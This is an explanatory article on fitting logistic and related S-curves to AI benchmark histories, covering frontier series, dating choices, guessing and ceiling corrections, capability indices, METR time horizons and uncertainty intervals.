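# Fitting logistic S-curves to AI benchmark scores: how many curves to use and how to test for a break

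## Benchmark histories, logistic curves and two meanings of inflection point

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A benchmark history lists those scores by model release date. Forecasters fit curves to these histories to describe how fast AI has improved and to project future progress. One common choice is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling.

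Most forecasters keep only the models that beat every earlier model on a benchmark, and this "frontier series" (or running maximum) rarely has more than about a dozen points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. The frontier series had 7 points for MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge), 8 for GPQA Diamond (a set of hard science questions) and 10 for HumanEval (a programming test).

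A forecaster with a dozen dated scores must therefore work out whether progress has followed one S-curve or two in succession, and whether something changed in late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

### Why benchmark scores level off

Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling, which is enough to make a benchmark's scores curve over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how scores depend on a model's capability. Models far too weak for the test score no better than guessing, which means 0% on many benchmarks and 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. In the middle range, scores rise in proportion to capability. Models far too strong for the test all score close to 100%, however much their capabilities differ.

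*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that as models improve, they soon answer all the easy questions on a benchmark, and a shrinking share of the test then distinguishes strong models from one another.

The real ceiling can also lie below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty questions, so a forecaster cannot simply assume that the curve ends at 100%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models score far above 58% on GSM8K, so they evidently earn marks on many of the questions that the reviewers rejected, and the ceiling cannot be found just by subtracting the rate of invalid questions from 100%.

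An exponential curve grows by the same factor in every period and has no ceiling. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* gives an example from GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI output with that of human experts. The management professor Ethan Mollick had published an exponential curve for it that doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026. At that pace the curve would pass 100%, the highest possible score, around 21 April, and the models' scores could not follow it any further.

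### The logistic curve

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838 as a model of population growth. Growth in this model is proportional to two things at once: the level y already reached, and the share of the room still left below a ceiling L. In symbols,

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where dy/dt is the speed of growth and k is a constant. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away.

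The curve itself follows in a few steps. Take the ratio of the level reached to the gap that remains, r = y/(L − y). The equation above implies that dr/dt = k · r, so this ratio grows exponentially for as long as the process lasts. Let t0 be the date at which the ratio equals 1. Then r = exp(k(t − t0)), and solving for y gives

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The curve has three parameters. The ceiling L is the value the curve approaches. The growth rate k sets how steep the S is. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve reaches half of L and rises fastest.

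Suppose that a benchmark has a ceiling of 90%, a growth rate of 2 per year and a midpoint on 1 July 2023. The dates 2.2/k before and after the midpoint, here 1.1 years each way, are convenient markers:

| Date | Share of the ceiling | Score | Speed of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 − 2.2/k (late May 2022) | 10% | 9% | 16 points a year |
| t0 (1 July 2023) | 50% | 45% | 45 points a year |
| t0 + 2.2/k (early August 2024) | 90% | 81% | 16 points a year |

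The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes (ln 81)/k, or about 4.4/k, which is 2.2 years in this example. *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) gives the steepness of its curves as this duration, since a number of years is easier to picture than a growth rate.

It is less obvious why test scores should obey an equation about populations. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, requires a "species" that can multiply and a niche of limited size before a forecaster may treat logistic growth as a natural law. Correct answers do not breed. A better justification comes from the way a test converts capability into a score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's article, models the score of a model on a benchmark as

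score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If the capability of the best models rises by a steady amount g each year, the best score traces a logistic curve in time, with growth rate k = α · g. Its midpoint falls on the date when capability equals difficulty.

Scores on a benchmark rise more slowly after the midpoint of the logistic curve, even if AI keeps improving at the same pace. Something like this happened with GPQA Diamond. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve to its frontier series through 2025 and got a ceiling of 92%. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, a single number per model estimated from many benchmarks, rose linearly by 14 points a year after September 2024. The levelling-off on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown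 in AI.

### Least squares, residuals and overfitting

Fitting a curve means choosing values for its parameters. Each model's residual is its observed score minus the height of the curve on the same date. Least squares chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring keeps positive and negative residuals from cancelling out and gives large residuals extra weight, so one residual of 6 points counts as much as four residuals of 3 points.

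Suppose three models scored 12%, 44% and 79% on the dates in the table above. The example curve passes through 9%, 45% and 81%, so the residuals are 3, −1 and −2, and their squares add up to 14. A computer search finds a curve that runs through all three points, with a ceiling of 93.9%, a growth rate of 1.63 and a midpoint four weeks later than the example curve's, so its sum of squares is zero.

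The perfect fit is very weak evidence that the scores follow a logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that three exact observations are enough to determine a logistic curve's three parameters. That leaves no data to check the shape. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the last model had scored 84% instead of 79%, the fitted curve would have a ceiling of about 105%, which no model can reach.

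Overfitting means matching the noise in the observed points, which improves the fit but makes predictions worse. Benchmark scores are noisy because a model's result depends partly on chance and on how the tester set up the test. The risk of overfitting grows with the number of parameters. Adding a parameter never worsens the best attainable fit, because fitting can set it to a value at which it has no effect. A sum of two logistic curves has six parameters, so a history of twelve points provides two observations per parameter.

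Published fits are close to this limit. Krakauer fitted S-curves with four parameters to series of 7 to 10 points. The preferred curve for HumanEval was a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, with a fitted ceiling of 104%. For two of the five benchmarks, a straight line ranked above both S-curves when the comparison penalized extra parameters.

A forecaster should look at the order of the residuals as well as their size. If the curve has the right shape, the points should scatter on both sides of it. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes that the exponential curve on Mollick's chart of GPQA Diamond lay above all of the latest eight models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. Such runs of points on one side suggest that the curve bends in the wrong way.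 The GDPval chart had no such runs and the fit was very close, but it used only five observations, and almost any accelerating curve would have fitted them.

Comparing curves with different numbers of parameters takes extra care. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a curve built from two logistics to estimates of the length of task that AI models can complete. Its mean squared residual was 204, against 340 for an exponential curve. Their curve has six parameters and the exponential has two, and they concede that this difference keeps the comparison from being rigorous.

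Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves often fit a completed history very well but still forecast badly from an incomplete one. Early points give a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. A more demanding test than comparing fits to the full history is to hide the later scores, fit the curve to the earlier ones and measure how far the predictions miss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ranks its candidate curves this way.

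### Midpoint and break

People discussing AI progress use "inflection point" for two nearly opposite things, which causes trouble. In mathematics, it is a point where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. Ge and colleagues define it formally as a point where the second derivative changes sign. A logistic curve has one such point, t0, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. A forecaster who says AI has passed its inflection point in this sense expects smaller gains ahead.

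Journalists and many AI researchers use "inflection point" to mean a date when progress took off, not the point on a logistic curve where growth begins to slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Local News Matters' *Competition in the AI sector is heating up* (2024) calls that launch the "real inflection point" for a field that had long seemed stagnant. A year after the launch, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it an inflection point in AI, "but not the only one" (Daily Maverick, 2023).

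"Inflection point" can mean either a midpoint or a break. The *midpoint* is the date t0 at which a logistic curve's growth starts to slow. A *break* is a date at which the process behind the scores changes pace or level. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in pace in April 2024, when growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index became 90% faster. In its later analysis, Epoch AI found a break in both level and pace among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

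The difference is easiest to see by plotting the speed of growth instead of the score. For a single logistic curve, this plot is one smooth hill that peaks at the midpoint. The curve has no break, because the same L, k and t0 apply throughout, but growth still speeds up a great deal before the midpoint. In the example above, it rises from 16 points a year in late May 2022 to 45 points a year in July 2023. Someone watching the scores might well conclude, mistakenly, that a major event in between had caused the acceleration. A single logistic curve steepens until its midpoint, so a claim about a break needs evidence of more steepening than the curve already produces.

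A double logistic is the sum of two logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. If the midpoints are far enough apart, the slope of the sum has two peaks with a dip between them, so scores rise more slowly for a while before they pick up again. If the midpoints are close together, the peaks merge into one. For two curves of equal height with a growth rate of 2 per year, the dip appears only when the midpoints are more than about 1.3 years apart.

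Marchetti and colleagues fitted a sum of two logistic curves to the population of Japan from 1100 to 1992. The first curve adds 28 million people to a base of 5 million, with a midpoint in 1537, and the second adds 103 million, with a midpoint in 1950. Their parameters imply growth of about 60,000 people a year at the first midpoint and 1.2 million a year at the second. Between the two midpoints, growth falls to about 25,000 a year around 1790.

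The bottom of that valley is also a mathematical inflection point, but there growth stops slowing down and starts speeding up, which is much closer to what people mean when they call ChatGPT an inflection point. It is still an unreliable way to date a break. Marchetti and colleagues link Japan's second wave to its eager adoption of Western technology from the 1860s, but the fitted curve begins to turn upward some seventy years earlier.

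## Preparing the scores: which models, which dates, which scale

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to decide which models to include, which date to give each one, how to correct for guessing and faulty questions, and which scale to use. Any of these decisions can change the shape of the series.

### Which models

A curve fitted to every model tracks the typical score, which depends on how many small, cheap models developers release and evaluators test. In Epoch AI's table of index scores, the weakest model released in April 2023 scored 54 and the weakest from July 2026 scored 145. The record rose much less over the same period, from 126 to 162. A curve through all the models would therefore climb faster than a curve through the best ones.

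The frontier series tracks the best that AI can do, which is usually what forecasters want to know, but it discards most of the data. Of the more than 200 models in the table, only 19 beat every earlier model. One of them was GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record came almost a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5.

That plateau may not be real, because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, which includes the scores of the next four record-holders. If GPT-4's true level was 122, the frontier rose by more than four points that year.

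Errors like this tend to push a running maximum upwards. Suppose ten models have the same ability, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, about three of the ten will set a record (counting the first), and the last record will be about 3 points above the true ability. The series then shows progress even though the models did not improve, and testing more models makes the effect larger.

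The errors are also not independent. When a model sets a record partly by luck, every later model that fails to beat it is excluded, and the model that finally does is more likely to have been lucky too. The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a least-squares fit assume independent errors, so they understate the curve's uncertainty. A running maximum also cannot fall, and the months since the latest record add no points, so the fit does not account for a stall at the end of the series, which would be the best evidence of a ceiling.

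In its 2026 comparison of eight trend curves, Epoch AI prepared every dataset in four ways to see whether the conclusions depended on the preparation.

| Preparation | Points in the series | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | One for each record-breaking model | Few points, and busy periods get more weight |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Scores can fall as well as rise |
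| Daily maximum | The best score so far, on every day | Flat steps with sudden jumps |
| Daily interpolated | Every day, on straight lines between successive records | Gradual climbs in place of jumps |

The first rule was Epoch AI's default in earlier work. Named releases are a useful check on it because selecting models by name rather than by score does not favour lucky results. The daily maximum gives a quiet month as much weight as a busy one. Epoch AI added interpolation because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

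The two daily versions can differ a lot around a jump. The record stood at 130.0 from 20 June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September. The daily maximum shows the whole gain on 12 September, while interpolation spreads it over the preceding 84 days, so the acceleration seems to begin in June, before the first reasoning model was released. Both versions turn the 19 records into about 1,200 daily values without adding information, and a forecaster could mistake these for 1,200 observations.

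Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four preparations. This suggests that they don't depend much on release frequency or the choice of models, but all four preparations use the same underlying scores, so any errors in those scores affect all of them.

### Which date

A model has an announcement date, a public release date and a date of first evaluation. If every date in a series is late by the same amount, the fitted midpoint is late by that amount, but the growth rate and ceiling do not change. Uneven delays distort the fit more because they stretch some parts of the curve and squeeze others.

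The announcement date is a common choice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used the day the developer first made the model public. The paper introduced the time horizon of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team tested substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the original models' dates.

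Evaluation dates are less suitable because testing takes time and evaluators skip models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. In May 2026 the page still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have held the record, the series shows the advance only when METR tests a later model.

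The date and the score can also belong to different versions of a model. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version that Anthropic shared before the launch on 7 April 2026. Alexander Barry, who has analysed METR's time horizons, points out that this version seems to have been notably less capable than the launched one. Plotting the early version's score at the launch date makes the frontier look lower than it was.

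The date assigned to GPT-3.5 is especially important when testing whether ChatGPT changed the trend. Epoch AI dates its GPT-3.5 result to March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, which ran on a model from the same series. Using ChatGPT's release date instead would move one of the few early points from well before the proposed break to the day of the break.

### Floors, ceilings and testing conditions

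Epoch AI corrected for guessing and for ceilings below 100% on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning programming tasks, with the formula

corrected score = max(0, (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate))

Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25% on average, and faulty questions limit the best possible score to 95%. A raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%, so the midpoint of the S-curve lies at a raw score of 60%. A three-parameter logistic curve fitted to the raw scores rises from zero, so it would put the midpoint at half the ceiling, 47.5%, and date it too early.

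The formula sets any score below the guessing rate to zero, so luck can only raise the early points. On a test with a 25% guessing rate, a weak model that scores 28% through good luck gets a corrected score of 4%, but an equally weak one that scores 22% through bad luck gets 0% instead of a negative score.

The correction depends on a good estimate of the maximum achievable score. Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it treats 57% as a perfect score. A raw score of 50% becomes 88% after correction.

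Changes in testing conditions are harder to correct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that outside sources often test different models with different scaffolds, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed, and METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. Both try to measure the best a model can do, so part of the rise in their series may come from better tools. An old model might beat its recorded score if retested today.

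A change of evaluation method partway through a series can produce a jump that looks like a break. The safest course is to use scores from one evaluator with one set-up. If that leaves too few points, a forecaster should at least note the date of each change and check whether the supposed break falls on one of those dates.

### Why steady progress produces an S-curve

Suppose that the capability of the best models rises in a straight line,

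C(t) = a + b · t

where a is capability at time zero and b is the gain per year. As before, the score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Substituting the first equation into the second changes α(C − D) into α(a + bt − D). Taking αb outside the bracket gives αb · (t − (D − a)/b), and so

y(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αb · (t − (D − a)/b)))

This is a logistic curve in time, with ceiling 1, growth rate k = αb and midpoint t0 = (D − a)/b. A harder benchmark has the same curve, shifted later. The growth rate depends on both the speed of progress, b, and a property of the test, α. A steep curve may mean that AI improved quickly or that the tasks were all about equally hard, and we can't tell which from one benchmark's scores.

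Suppose that capability gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and that a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15:

| Start of year | Capability | Score | Gain since previous year | Log-odds of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 122 | 1.5% | | −4.2 |
| 2025 | 136 | 10.9% | 9.4 points | −2.1 |
| 2026 | 150 | 50.0% | 39.1 points | 0 |
| 2027 | 164 | 89.1% | 39.1 points | 2.1 |
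| 2028 | 178 | 98.5% | 9.4 points | 4.2 |

The score rises only a quarter as much in 2027 as in 2026, although capability rises by 14 points in both years. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes reading speed-ups and inflection points off raw scores, and these figures support that criticism.

A real slowdown would flatten the curve as well. If the yearly gain in capability fell to 7 points at the start of 2026, the score would reach 74% after one year and 89% after two. On a percentage chart, this would look like another S-curve approaching its ceiling.

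The last column of the table separates the two cases. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), the ratio of the marks gained to the marks missed. For a logistic curve this ratio grows exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = k · (t − t0)

With steady progress, the log-odds rise by 2.1 every year. In the slowdown, they rise by only 1.05 a year from 2026, so the line visibly bends. For a ceiling L below 100%, the odds become y/(L − y).

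The log-odds transform magnifies small errors near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and a score of 100% has no finite value. The transform also needs the right ceiling. If faulty questions stop all models at 92% and the forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds level off at about 2.4 and falsely suggest a slowdown. Scores close to the ceiling should get little weight on this scale.

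### Joining benchmarks into a capability index

One benchmark covers only a short period, even if its scores are free of error. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a longer series has to combine several of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using the same logistic equation as above. A computer search finds the values that best reproduce all the scores together, with a small penalty on extreme values. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

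Epoch AI determines the relative difficulty of benchmarks from models scored on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and a model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. The second is then about 2 units harder. If a newer model gets almost everything right on the first and scores 50% on the second, it is about 2 units more capable than the older one, a difference that the first benchmark could not have measured.

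The equation contains only differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new data can shift the values of old ones. A forecaster should therefore take the whole series from one version.

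The fit uses no release dates, so the frontier's roughly straight rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. But the current index leaves out models from before 2023, for lack of data, and requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. It therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the trend changed in November 2022.

The main criticism is that one number cannot describe many abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three underlying abilities in language models, and attributes much of the disagreement to changes in the set of models tested.

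Epoch AI argues that the single number still predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which let a forecaster check whether a trend holds in each field. This is a good defence of using the single number for the long-run trend, but it does less to settle whether a particular bend is real, because a change in the mix of benchmarks could produce one.

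Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that the index may have exaggerated the gains of new reasoning models during the acceleration of 2024 by tilting towards their strengths. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models did best. The new benchmarks' slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since steeper slopes would also appear if the index were working correctly.

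Lewis also objects that the logistic equation determines what counts as an equal step. Epoch AI tried replacing it with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores just as well. Lewis accepts that such a change would leave the broad rise much the same and mostly alter the small gaps between models. Forecasters can therefore trust the ECI's general direction more than its details, such as small changes in slope.

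### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR's scale has a more concrete unit, the time a task takes people to complete. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks in software and research engineering, ranging from one-second choices to projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model made about eight attempts at every task.

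For each model the team fitted a logistic curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p equals one half. This S-curve describes how a single model's success varies with task length. Plotting each model's h against its release date gives the trend over calendar time.

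The horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so forecasters usually take their logarithm, which turns METR's exponential trend into a straight line. Without the logarithm, the latest models dominate the fit. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, and it is hard to believe that capability grew that much.

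The ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon show much the same trend. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. A claim that AI progress is linear, exponential or S-shaped therefore needs to specify the scale.

The horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies this as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and a handful of research-engineering tasks explained nearly all of the difference. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks, each one to four hours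 long, largely determined the horizons of leading models in 2025.

Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its scores improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

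METR replies that the trend is more reliable than any single value. All the models take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together and has little effect on the slope. METR (2026) adds that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds when the series spans such a large range. Tests in other fields give some support. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, in mathematics, science questions and software. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

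The reply is weaker for changes in the trend, because an error that affects only long tasks changes the latest horizons but not the early ones. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings, so systematic errors in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced that assumption with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

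Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline, a variant of METR's method, by all 12 of their measures. The largest improvements were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is thus a good record of ability on its tasks even where the stated number of minutes is wrong, and the logarithm of the horizon is a reasonable series to fit a curve to. Converting a forecast back into hours is riskier, because the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where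 METR's tasks end.

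## Fitting a single logistic curve

Suppose six record-breaking models come out at half-year intervals and score 6%, 10%, 28%, 45%, 71% and 83% on a benchmark. Reviewers have found that 5% of the questions are faulty, so the best achievable score is 95%. The forecaster has several choices to make before fitting a logistic curve to these scores.

### The procedure

The most important choice is whether to fix the floor and ceiling or estimate them from the data. Here the floor is fixed at the guessing rate, which is zero, and the ceiling at 95%, so only the growth rate k and the midpoint t0 are left to estimate. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also fitted two-parameter curves in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They set the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench, they used 1.67,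 the average of the designers' estimates of the best achievable score on each task.

The fit then needs starting values, because the computer works by improving on a first guess, and a bad guess can leave it stuck on a poor curve. You can get good starting values from the log-odds plot. With the ceiling at 95%, a straight line through the log-odds of the six scores has a slope of 1.92, which is the starting value for k, and crosses zero at 1.49 years, which is the starting value for t0. If the ceiling is unknown, a guess slightly above the best score so far is good enough for this step.

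Bounds on the parameters keep the search away from impossible values. The growth rate has to be positive, and a free ceiling has to lie between roughly the best score so far and 100%. If the search ends on one of these bounds, the scores have not determined that parameter, and the forecaster should say so when reporting its value.

The computer now adjusts k and t0 to minimize the sum of squared residuals. It should repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, a study of tumour growth curves, used three starting points for each fit. In the example, the search moves only a little, to a growth rate of 1.97 and a midpoint at 1.50 years:

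| Years since first model | Score | Log-odds | Fitted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | −2.7 | 4.7% | +1.3 |
| 0.5 | 10% | −2.1 | 11.6% | −1.6 |
| 1 | 28% | −0.9 | 25.8% | +2.2 |
| 1.5 | 45% | −0.1 | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.1 | 69.2% | +1.8 |
| 2.5 | 83% | 1.9 | 83.4% | −0.4 |

Plain least squares treats all the scores as equally precise. Modis prefers to divide each residual by the uncertainty of its data point before squaring, but concedes that forecasters can usually estimate that uncertainty only roughly. It is easier to estimate for benchmarks than for most data. On a test of n questions, chance alone gives a score p a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions, this is 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.3 at 10%. The error from prompts and tools is harder to estimate.

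The last check on the fit is to look for runs of residuals with the same sign. The signs in the table alternate, so they don't suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. A run at the end of the series is the most worrying for forecasting, because if the latest models all lie above the curve, its forecasts will probably be too low. But short runs are weak evidence, since the last three residuals will share a sign about one time in four even if the curve is right.

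### Intervals for the parameters

A fitted ceiling is of little use without a range of uncertainty, which profile likelihood can provide. The forecaster fixes the ceiling at each of many trial values, refits the other parameters, and records the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed scores are under the curve. The 95% interval contains every ceiling whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

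If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the interval under this rule includes every ceiling whose best fit has a sum of squares within 3.84σ² of the minimum. If σ is 2 points, that margin is 15.4. In the example, fitting the ceiling as well gives a best estimate of 96% and a sum of squares of 18.6, so the limit is 18.6 + 15.4 = 34.0. The sum stays below this limit for ceilings between about 87% and 109%. This interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the scores rule out low ceilings. The forecaster can discard the part above 100%.

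This interval is probably too narrow. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) explains that the cut-off comes from a theorem about very large samples, but the sample here is only six models. The calculation also assumes independent errors, and the errors in a running maximum are not independent.

The bootstrap is the main alternative. The forecaster draws models at random from the series, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same length, then refits the curve and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the fitted ceilings forms the interval. Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples to find a range of dates on which AI agents might reach a 90% success rate. The method works less well on very short series. With six models, about a third of the samples leave out the latest one, which usually carries the most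 information about the ceiling. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping all the dates and adding fresh random errors to the fitted curve.

Both methods assume that the true curve is logistic. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calculates 90% prediction intervals for its benchmark forecasts from the residuals and the standard errors of the parameters, and warns that the overall uncertainty is higher.

### Asymmetric curves

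A logistic curve is symmetric, so it approaches its ceiling the same way it left its floor, and its midpoint is always at half the ceiling. In *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, Tsoularis (2001) calls this an undesirable restriction and reviews several curves that relax it, two of which forecasters use most often.

The Gompertz curve rises quickly at first and then approaches its ceiling slowly:

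y(t) = L · exp(−exp(−k(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve has three parameters, like the logistic curve, but its growth peaks at L/e, about 37% of the ceiling L. With rate parameter k, the climb from 10% of the ceiling to that point takes time 0.83/k, and the climb from there to 90% takes 2.25/k.

The Richards curve has a fourth parameter, ν, which sets the degree of asymmetry:

y(t) = L / (1 + ν · exp(−k(t − t0)))^(1/ν)

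Growth peaks at t0, when the curve equals L/(1 + ν)^(1/ν). The curve is logistic when ν = 1 and approaches the Gompertz curve as ν approaches zero. With ν = 3, growth peaks at 63% of the ceiling, so the curve rises slowly and then levels off abruptly.

Steady progress in capability produces a symmetric curve if the benchmark's tasks are spread evenly around their average difficulty. A Gompertz curve makes more sense if the test has a long tail of very hard tasks, or if progress slows as scores rise. For a Gompertz curve, the log-odds plot should bend downwards, while a plot of −ln(−ln(y/L)), where y is the score and L is the ceiling, should be straight. This comparison requires a reliable estimate of L.

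The choice of curve can change the fitted ceiling a lot. A Gompertz curve with a free ceiling, fitted to the same six scores, levels off at about 125%, compared with 96% for the logistic curve. It also fits worse, with a sum of squared errors of 33 against 19. Krakauer's Gompertz curve for HumanEval also had a ceiling above 100%, though only at 104%.

Biologists have had a similar problem with coral regrowth. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) fitted all three curves to data from Lady Musgrave Reef and estimated the timescale of regrowth as 712 days with the Gompertz curve, 400 with the logistic and 259 with the Richards. The estimates differ partly because the growth rate k has a different meaning in each formula. Forecasters should therefore compare curves using a measure that means the same thing for all of them, such as the time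 taken to climb from 10% to 90%, instead of k.

Extra flexibility also makes the parameters harder to estimate. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, another study of coral, found that the data were sufficient to estimate the parameters of a logistic curve, but not those of a Gompertz or Richards curve. With ten benchmark scores, the fourth parameter of a Richards curve is rarely worth adding. Criteria that penalize extra parameters, such as AIC, help to decide, but a known reason for the asymmetry is a better guide.

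The choice of curve affects the estimated final level much less once growth is nearly complete. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* used a more detailed model to simulate the growth of a ball of tumour cells to a final radius of 320 micrometres. A logistic curve gave a final radius of 316 micrometres and a modified Gompertz curve gave 317, though their growth rates differed by a fifth.

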